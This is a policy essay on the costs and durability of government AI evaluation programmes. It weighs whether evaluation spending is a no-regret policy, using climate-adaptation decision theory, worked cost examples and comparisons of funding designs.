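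Access can also stop for safety reasons. After the incident on 28 July, AISI ended all related runs and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations in July. Even a pause of a few weeks could cover the whole period in which a test result would affect a model's release.

American law gives the centre no right to demand access. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can choose to give the government a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced in November, that would make such access compulsory and assign the reviews to the National Security Agency. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.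 Even a legal right of access would therefore be of little use unless tests and staff were ready before the model arrived.

### Whether people and access are the lasting asset

An evaluator could recover more easily from losing all its tests than from losing all its staff and access agreements. The team could build new tests, perhaps within a year, and many of the old ones would soon have needed replacing anyway. Without staff and access, the evaluator would have no one to update its tests and no closed models to run them on. An access agreement can also cover models that don't exist yet, whereas a test usually becomes less useful as models improve.

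The events of 2026 partly support this view. AISI's staff contained the July incident within an hour of discovering it, although the environment had no monitoring designed for that purpose. CAISI kept testing models while its leadership changed, according to Transformer's sources, so a team doesn't necessarily lose its abilities when its director leaves.

But a programme can also lose its people and access faster than it loses its tests. A director lasted four days, and AISI cut off its own access to the strongest models within about an hour. These losses are likely to occur together, because skilled evaluators have less reason to stay when they can't test important models or publish what they find. If they leave, a new team can still use their files. Talent and access also don't guarantee influence. Transformer reports that CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on the government's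 decision to block access to two Anthropic models.

The disagreement is partly about what "lasting" means. An access agreement with a 20% chance of ending each year will last more than four years on average, much longer than a typical test of frontier models, but it could end next month. A test's decline is easier to plan for, because scores usually rise for some time before they reach the maximum, whereas an evaluator may lose access without warning.

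People and access are therefore the most valuable part of the core, but not the safest. A government can reduce the risk of losing them by putting agreements into law, keeping records that a new team could follow, and cooperating with evaluators in other countries. The joint test of Kimi K3 is a good example of cooperation, since either institute could keep using The Last Ones if the other closed. Cooperation offers less protection if a developer stops working with every government evaluator at once.

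### How large the durable core is

The evidence doesn't establish that 60% of a programme's value halves only every five years, as the earlier illustration assumed. In the hypothetical network test, the fake company accounted for £400,000 of the £1 million cost, so 40% is a more natural figure for that test. If 40% of a £10 million stock expired at this slower rate instead of 60%, the annual replacement cost would rise from £2.8 million to £3.5 million. If the share stayed at 60% but that part halved in value every two years, the cost would be £3.8 million. Evaluators could improve on these guesses by recording which parts of each test they reuse and how much work it takes to adapt them.

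The second column of the table below lists what has happened so far. The estimates in the third column are judgements, and an evaluator with better records should replace them.

| Part | Observed so far | Judgement of useful life | Main upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task items | FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in 14 months; success on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks rose from zero to 73% in about a year | One to two years for frontier models, then about six months for open ones | New tasks and repairs to grading |
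| Environments | A closed model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026 and an open one in July; it still separated models in August | Two to four years, if evaluators can add defences and new tasks | Containment, software updates and monitoring |
| Harnesses | Inspect has been in public use since May 2024 | Three to five years for the core software, about one year for an agent's tools and instructions | Support for new models and better agent tools |
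| Human baselines | AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its short hacking tasks; no end date observed | As long as the task and working conditions stay the same | New timings when either changes |
| Archived results | AISI's trend uses results from late 2024 onwards; researchers have reused records from The Last Ones | Ten years or more, if the records are complete | Storage, common formats and linking models |
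| Methods | Item response theory has been in use for more than 60 years | Decades, with revisions | Checking assumptions against new behaviour |
| Staff | CAISI's last two directors stayed for four days and three months, which says little about its engineers | Two to four years per person, longer for a team | Recruitment, training and good records |
| Access | AISI suspended access within an hour in July 2026; CAISI's testing reportedly continued after its agreements page disappeared | Several years on average, but it can end without warning | Legal backing, security and developers' trust |

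## Is evaluation spending still a no-regret policy?

Faster AI progress raises the cost of the tests that expire but barely changes the cost of an evaluation programme's durable core. A government therefore has to commit to a programme without knowing its cost or the value of its results. Planners of reservoirs and sea defences face similar uncertainty about the climate, and much of the vocabulary for policies that are worthwhile whatever happens comes from their work.

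### No-regret, low-regret and robust policies

The Vanuatu National Advisory Board, which advises a Pacific island government on climate change, calls a way of cutting emissions a no-regrets option if its other benefits, such as lower energy costs, at least cover its cost to society. It would be worth doing even if climate change didn't matter. The idea applies to any policy whose value depends on an uncertain future. If N(s) is what the policy gains in scenario s, after costs and compared with doing nothing, the policy is no-regret if

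N(s) > 0 in every scenario considered.

*Degrees of Change*, a Canadian report on adapting to a warmer climate, describes low-regret options as so cheap that a government would lose little if it turned out not to need them. A government can adopt a no-regret policy without knowing how likely each scenario is, but before adopting a low-regret policy, it has to judge whether the scenarios in which the policy pays off are likely enough to justify the possible loss.

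In the World Bank paper *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012) favour robust policies when the future is very hard to predict. A robust policy meets its goals across a range of plausible futures, whereas an optimal policy is the best one for the future that planners expect. The paper illustrates the difference with an invented government that wants to control floods and irrigate farms. More plus signs mean a better result.

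| Plan | Future like the past | More rain, more logging | Less rain | Less rain, more tree planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One medium dam | ++++ | −− | ++ | + |
| Two smaller dams, some forest management | +++ | + | +++ | ++ |
| One small dam, much forest management | ++ | ++ | ++ | +++ |

The medium dam is the best plan if the future resembles the past, but it does harm if rainfall increases. If doing nothing scores zero, the small dam and the two-dam plan are both no-regret. But a government that built the small dam could wish it had built the medium one. Decision theorists measure regret as the gap between the chosen option and the best one in hindsight. If each plus counts as one point and each minus as minus one, the largest possible regret is 4 points for the medium dam, 2 for the small dam and 1 for the two dams. A "no-regret" policy is therefore better than doing nothing, but it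 may turn out worse than another option the government had.

### The usual argument and its faulty premise

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 "low-regret" policies, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American evaluation centre. One of its criteria is that a policy should have some upside even if AI never automates its own development. A shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, words the criterion more loosely, as low costs or clear benefits in that case. A policy with low costs but no benefits would meet the looser wording, although it would lose money.

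The stronger claim, that public spending on AI evaluation is no-regret, needs four premises:

1. Evaluation improves decisions whether AI progress is fast or slow.
2. It also has everyday uses, such as helping public bodies choose software.
3. What the government buys stays useful.
4. The government has no better use for the money.

The first premise is plausible, since a test can give warning of a dangerous model or show that an expensive precaution is unnecessary.

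Evaluating everyday uses of AI can also save public money, however fast AI improves. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the previous year's number. It also describes a randomised trial in Colorado of an AI assistant for staff who handle benefit claims. The staff liked the assistant, but it didn't save them time.

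But a trial of office software and a test of whether a model can attack a network are different products. Colorado would learn nothing about its benefits assistant from the network test. The two can share staff, methods and some software, so everyday uses help justify the durable core, but not a suite of hacking tests. An advocate who counts the benefits of every kind of evaluation should also count all the costs.

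The argument fails at its third premise. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that produced the $84 million estimate, assumes that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". It concludes that the centre can hire many engineers at first and later move them to other work, such as running the tests. The assumption may hold for a test for propaganda in foreign models, which doesn't become easier just because models become more capable. But it is false for the tests that matter most for early warning, such as the UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year.

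If tests expire that fast, the engineers can't move on to other work. The Institute for Progress allows $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running evaluations, and the centre would have to keep paying for both. The estimate also sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million. If running the best models became three times as expensive, the low end of the yearly increase in recent years, computing would cost $11 million more. The $84 million would still pay for a large programme, but a smaller one than the institute had in mind.

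The argument can do without lasting tests if the third premise is replaced by a claim about each year:

3′. In every scenario considered, a year of up-to-date results is worth more than the cost of keeping the programme up to date for that year.

This claim is much harder to establish than the original one, because it requires estimating what evaluation results are worth when AI progress is slow and little seems to be at stake.

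### A worked example

Suppose that a suite of tests costs £4 million and that the durable core, which includes the staff who run the tests, costs £3 million a year. If a suite stays useful for u months, the programme costs

3 + 4 × 12/u

in millions of pounds a year. Under fast progress, a suite lasts six months, so the government buys two a year and spends £11 million. Under slow progress, a suite lasts three years and the programme costs about £4.3 million a year. Suppose also that up-to-date results are worth £30 million a year under fast progress, because officials have more dangerous models to deal with.

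| | Fast progress | Slow progress, useful results | Slow progress, less useful results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life of a suite | 6 months | 3 years | 3 years |
| Yearly cost | £11m | £4.3m | £4.3m |
| Yearly value of results | £30m | £6m | £3m |
| Yearly gain or loss | +£19m | +£1.7m | −£1.3m |

The programme is no-regret only if its results are worth more than £4.3 million a year under slow progress. They could be if, for example, reassuring results let hospitals and banks avoid an unnecessary £10 million precaution once every two years. If the results are worth only £3 million a year, the policy is low-regret. It is still worth funding if the chance of fast progress is above about 7%, because the possible gain of £19 million then outweighs the more likely loss of £1.3 million.

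The programme is harder to justify when progress is slow, even though tests then last longer. About 70% of its cost in the slow scenario is the core, which the government must fund regardless of how long the tests last. Even if the tests lasted for ever, their results would have to be worth £3 million a year for the programme to break even. In the fast scenario, the programme's benefits would exceed its costs as long as a suite lasted more than about 1.8 months.

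These conclusions depend on two invented figures, the £30 million and the value of slow-case results. A real programme could replace them with estimates from the officials who use its results. It should put most effort into the slow-case estimate, because a small error there can change the answer.

### What the forecasts imply

The useful life of a suite depends on how fast AI capabilities grow. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Suppose that models master a suite after their time horizon has doubled one and a half times. If each doubling takes d months, the suite lasts 1.5d months and the programme in the example costs 3 + 32/d.

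| Time to double | Life of a suite | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | £11.0m |
| 7 months | 10.5 months | £7.6m |
| 24 months | 3 years | £4.3m |

The fast scenario therefore doesn't require progress to speed up. It follows from a doubling time of four months, which is roughly how quickly METR's time horizons have doubled for recent models. Fist and colleagues give a doubling time of seven months, which matches METR's record since 2019. The slow scenario would require progress to become several times slower than either rate.

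If AI research is soon automated, as some forecast, evaluations may stay useful for even less time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that AI systems play a growing part in research at the leading companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is coming. According to Fist and colleagues, estimates from leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic point to full automation by 2028, while a simple model from METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The companies' dates are partly targets, and METR's model extrapolates from past trends.

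Evidence on whether automation has already sped up progress is mixed. Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, but Fist and colleagues report that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. They also explain why full automation might only continue the current trend. For example, research may run short of computing power or data, and skill at problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work.

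If the trend stays steady, evaluation suites will last months rather than years. People who expect no acceleration sometimes cite the steady trend as a reason to relax about evaluation, but it doesn't support the slow scenario. That scenario needs a separate argument, such as one that AI companies are about to run out of money or data.

The programme could stop being worthwhile if AI advanced much faster. Fist and colleagues consider whether jumps as large as the one they attribute to Claude Mythos could come every week or every day. If suites lasted one month, keeping them current would cost £51 million a year in the example, far more than the £30 million the results are worth, and nobody could build them in time anyway. Advocates can therefore claim only that the policy is no-regret across the moderately fast and slow scenarios. They should also plan to spend the money on something else,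 such as stronger network defences, if tests began to expire faster than anyone could write them.

### Buying later

A sceptic might prefer to wait until a dangerous model is close, since tests bought today will soon be out of date. By then, officials will also know more about which tests they need.

Hallegatte and colleagues reject this reasoning in general. They argue that waiting for more information is never an option, because somebody has to produce it through experiments and monitoring. That claim is too strong for AI, since developers and private evaluators would publish some results even if the government did nothing. A government could reasonably put off buying a particular evaluation suite.

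A government can't put off hiring in the same way. Building a suite takes months even for an experienced team, and a government without a team has to recruit one first. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell investments for the American government's difficulty in competing for AI specialists. Extra money in an emergency would not remove these obstacles. When Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared in 2026, the White House hastily set up a task force, according to the Institute for Progress, and the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later.

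In the example, suppose that a government with a durable core can produce a suite in six months, while one without a core needs 18. If fast progress begins, having the core ready provides an extra year of up-to-date results, a gain of £19 million. The core costs £3 million a year, so it is worth keeping if the chance that fast progress begins in a given year is above about 16%, even if the team does nothing useful in the meantime. If the team's everyday work is worth £2 million a year, the threshold falls to about 5%.

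In *To Mitigate or to Adapt*, Shalizi and Lecocq consider it critical to act before climate damage occurs, but warn that governments may regret doing so if the damage is smaller than expected or happens somewhere else. Uncertainty about location favours measures that aren't tied to one site or that are taken afterwards. Similarly, a government that doesn't know whether AI will first cause serious trouble in hacking or biology can pay for core tests that serve both and delay some of the specialised suites.

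A short useful life makes some mistakes cheaper. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) recommends reversible choices and shorter decision horizons, and slides by Hallegatte (2010) list shorter investment lifetimes as one way to prepare for an uncertain climate. Suppose a government in the slow scenario discovers that its results are worth only £3 million a year, which just covers the cost of the core. It has lost the £4 million it paid for the suite, but it can decline to buy another. It would have lost more if it had paid for a decade of tests in advance.

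Disbanding the core evaluation team is harder to reverse than keeping it. Hallegatte and colleagues point out that a government can refuse permission to build on a flood plain and reverse that decision almost immediately, but it can't easily remove a town. Keeping the team is like refusing permission, because the government can disband the team at any time. If it does so too early, replacing the team could take more than a year.

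### Tests as training targets

A public test can do harm as well as good, because developers may train models to do well on it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter*, written to influence American AI policy, presents this as an advantage and claims that benchmarks "accelerate progress toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A government that funds public tests because it is worried about dangerous capabilities might therefore help developers reach those capabilities sooner.

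Whether this matters depends on the test. The Institute for Progress' *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025) proposes a government office that would keep commissioning evaluations and grand challenges to steer developers towards public goals. A government can publish a test that makes a good target, such as one of medical diagnosis, and keep secret a test that makes a bad one, such as one of how well a model breaks into networks. However, a secret test becomes less secret each time the government runs it on a developer's computers.

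Safety tests fall somewhere in between. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses 24,000 human-written prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. The public benefits if developers train their models to respond safely to such prompts in general, but if the models learn to handle only the prompts in the test, their scores improve and the danger remains. MLCommons (2026) therefore administers the test privately and holds sets of prompts in reserve.

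In the worked example, a programme would have to do more than £19 million of harm a year under fast progress to leave the government worse off than if it had done nothing. Under slow progress, with results worth £6 million, the threshold is £1.7 million. Despite the objection, a mostly secret programme would therefore probably remain a no-regret policy if progress is fast, but it could easily stop being one if progress is slow.

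### Better uses of the money

The fourth premise, that the government has no better use for the money, gets the least attention. The Institute for Progress describes the programme, at $84 million a year, as an exceptional return on investment and notes that this is about the price of one F-35 fighter. But it estimates only the programme's cost, not its return. The comparison with a fighter shows only that the American government can afford the programme.

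Suppose the government could instead spend the money on repairing weak hospital networks, and each pound spent this way prevented £1.50 of damage in either scenario. Under slow progress, spending £4.3 million on repairs would yield a net gain of about £2.2 million. Spending the same amount on evaluation, with results worth £6 million, would yield £1.7 million, about £0.5 million less. The evaluation results would have to be worth about £6.5 million to match the repairs. Under fast progress, however, spending £11 million on repairs would yield a net gain of £5.5 million, while spending it on evaluation would yield £19 million.

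A government that chose evaluation would therefore regret at most £0.5 million a year, compared with £13.5 million for one that chose repairs. This favours evaluation unless the government is nearly certain that progress will be slow. However, repairs are probably worth more under fast progress, because better attackers would make weak networks more costly. If repairs returned about £2.73 for each pound, they would match evaluation in the fast scenario.

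The government can fund both evaluations and network repairs. Test results can show which networks need repair most urgently, and cheap repairs make each warning more valuable because officials can act on it sooner. But the first few million pounds of evaluation will probably inform the most important decisions, so the argument for starting a programme doesn't justify making it ten times larger.

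### Funding designs

If the cost of keeping tests current can vary between £4.3 million and £11 million a year, the form of funding affects what the programme achieves. The table compares three funding designs over three years, with the standing budget shown at two sizes. Results are worth £30 million a year under fast progress and £6 million under slow progress. The programme is assumed to start with a test suite ready.

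| Design | Spending if fast | Gain if fast | Spending if slow | Gain or loss if slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off grant for one suite and three years of core costs | £13m | £2m | £13m | £5m |
| Standing budget of £7m a year, with a new suite every year | £21m | £24m | £21m | −£3m |
| Standing budget of £11m a year, with a new suite every six months | £33m | £57m | £33m | −£15m |
| Core budget of £3m a year, with a renewal fund of up to £8m a year | £33m | £57m | £13m | £5m |

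The one-off grant works well if progress is slow, but under fast progress it leaves the government without current results for 30 of the 36 months. A standing budget large enough to avoid this wastes money on unnecessary replacements if progress is slow, although a sensible evaluator would reduce the loss by spending some of the money on other useful work. The renewal fund does best because it releases money for a new suite only when the old one is about to expire.

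If building a suite takes six months and the fund pays only after the old one has expired, half of every year passes without current results. The gain under fast progress then falls from £57 million to £24 million, which is no more than the gain from the £7 million standing budget. The fund should therefore release money once a suite is expected to last no longer than it takes to build another. Estimates of remaining life are often too optimistic, so the rule should also have a fixed trigger, such as the best model passing half the tasks.

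A retirement rule should name the decision a test is no longer useful for, since an old test may still be good enough for checking open models. Otherwise, the fund would pay for replacements that some users don't need.

An evaluator that receives money whenever a test expires has a reason to write tests that expire quickly, or to declare them expired too soon. Ho and colleagues describe a similar problem with a 1993 US law that tied agencies' performance measures to their budgets, which led agencies to set targets they knew they could meet. An outside panel should therefore decide when a test has expired, and the evaluator should have to explain why any test suite expired much sooner than the evaluator predicted.

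#### One-off money

Actual proposals contain parts of all three designs. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* separates a set-up cost of $155 million to $275 million from a yearly operating cost of $67 million to $155 million. A one-off grant suits the set-up cost, which includes secure computing facilities. But it would not cover operating costs, which would make up about 70% of the total over five years.

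The American centre already depends partly on temporary money. Its 2026 funding of about $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, according to Transformer. The Institute for Progress suggests using a Commerce Department fund for non-recurring expenses to speed up the centre's growth or cover gaps until Congress provides more. The fund would be a reasonable way to pay for a simulated network but a poor way to pay staff the centre wants to keep.

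Ho and colleagues propose that charitable foundations create an AI Evaluation Fund, which would spend all its money over a limited period on trials and partnerships with government. They also suggest an independent research organisation modelled on MDRC, which has run trials of social programmes since the 1970s. The fund could show that an approach works, but a permanent organisation would have to continue it.

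#### Standing budgets

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes adding $10 million to the US defence department's existing $10 million budget for testing and research. The department would test AI systems before buying them and again after deployment, and keep the results in a central repository. The memo acknowledges that nobody has agreed how often to repeat the tests. Without an agreed frequency, we can't tell whether $10 million is enough.

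A standing budget also needs people who know how to maintain tests. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) calls for continuous, adaptive benchmarks and for training in "benchmark carpentry". A government that funds new test suites without this training may be unable to spend the money well.

Another option is to reserve a small share of every programme's budget for evaluating it. Ho and colleagues report that an American commission recommended letting agencies do this, but Congress told agencies to use their existing procedures instead. They also report that the Treasury, which has more than 100,000 staff, employs fewer than five full-time evaluators. The amount reserved would grow as agencies bought more AI, so this option would suit trials like the one in Colorado, but it would not grow when hacking tests expired faster.

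A standing budget doesn't guarantee that an evaluation programme will last either. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, which helped American agencies run more than 120 evaluations from 2015 onwards, no longer exists. Ho and colleagues also found no public sign that a government programme for testing AI in realistic use had continued after its pilot. They think the Energy Department's AI test facilities are more likely to last because established national laboratories run them. A core budget probably needs a legal mandate, a permanent host institution or both.

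#### Renewal funds

AILuminate comes closest to having a renewal fund, though it stores replacement prompts instead of money. When developers may have seen some of the prompts, MLCommons can replace them without waiting for new ones to be written. MLCommons still expects the benchmark to degrade and has set up a Continuous Prompt Stewardship System to maintain it.

Stored prompts work well as replacements for leaked ones but less well when models improve, because the prompts don't get harder. A government evaluator might therefore keep spare tasks for a suite whose answers could leak, and money for a suite that models are likely to master. Keeping money lets the evaluator wait as long as it responsibly can before deciding what to build.

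#### Making developers pay

A draft American bill would shift some of the cost to AI companies. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, developers of frontier models would regularly have to hire outside auditors licensed by CAISI. The auditors would judge whether each company was doing enough about catastrophic risks, but companies would not have to follow their advice.

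The government would still need a core to judge whether the auditors' tests worked, especially because companies that choose their own auditors have a reason to prefer lenient ones. If companies paid for all the suites in the worked example, the government would pay £3 million a year in both scenarios. The total cost to society would still be £11 million under fast progress and £4.3 million under slow progress, so the results would have to be worth as much as before for the policy to be no-regret.
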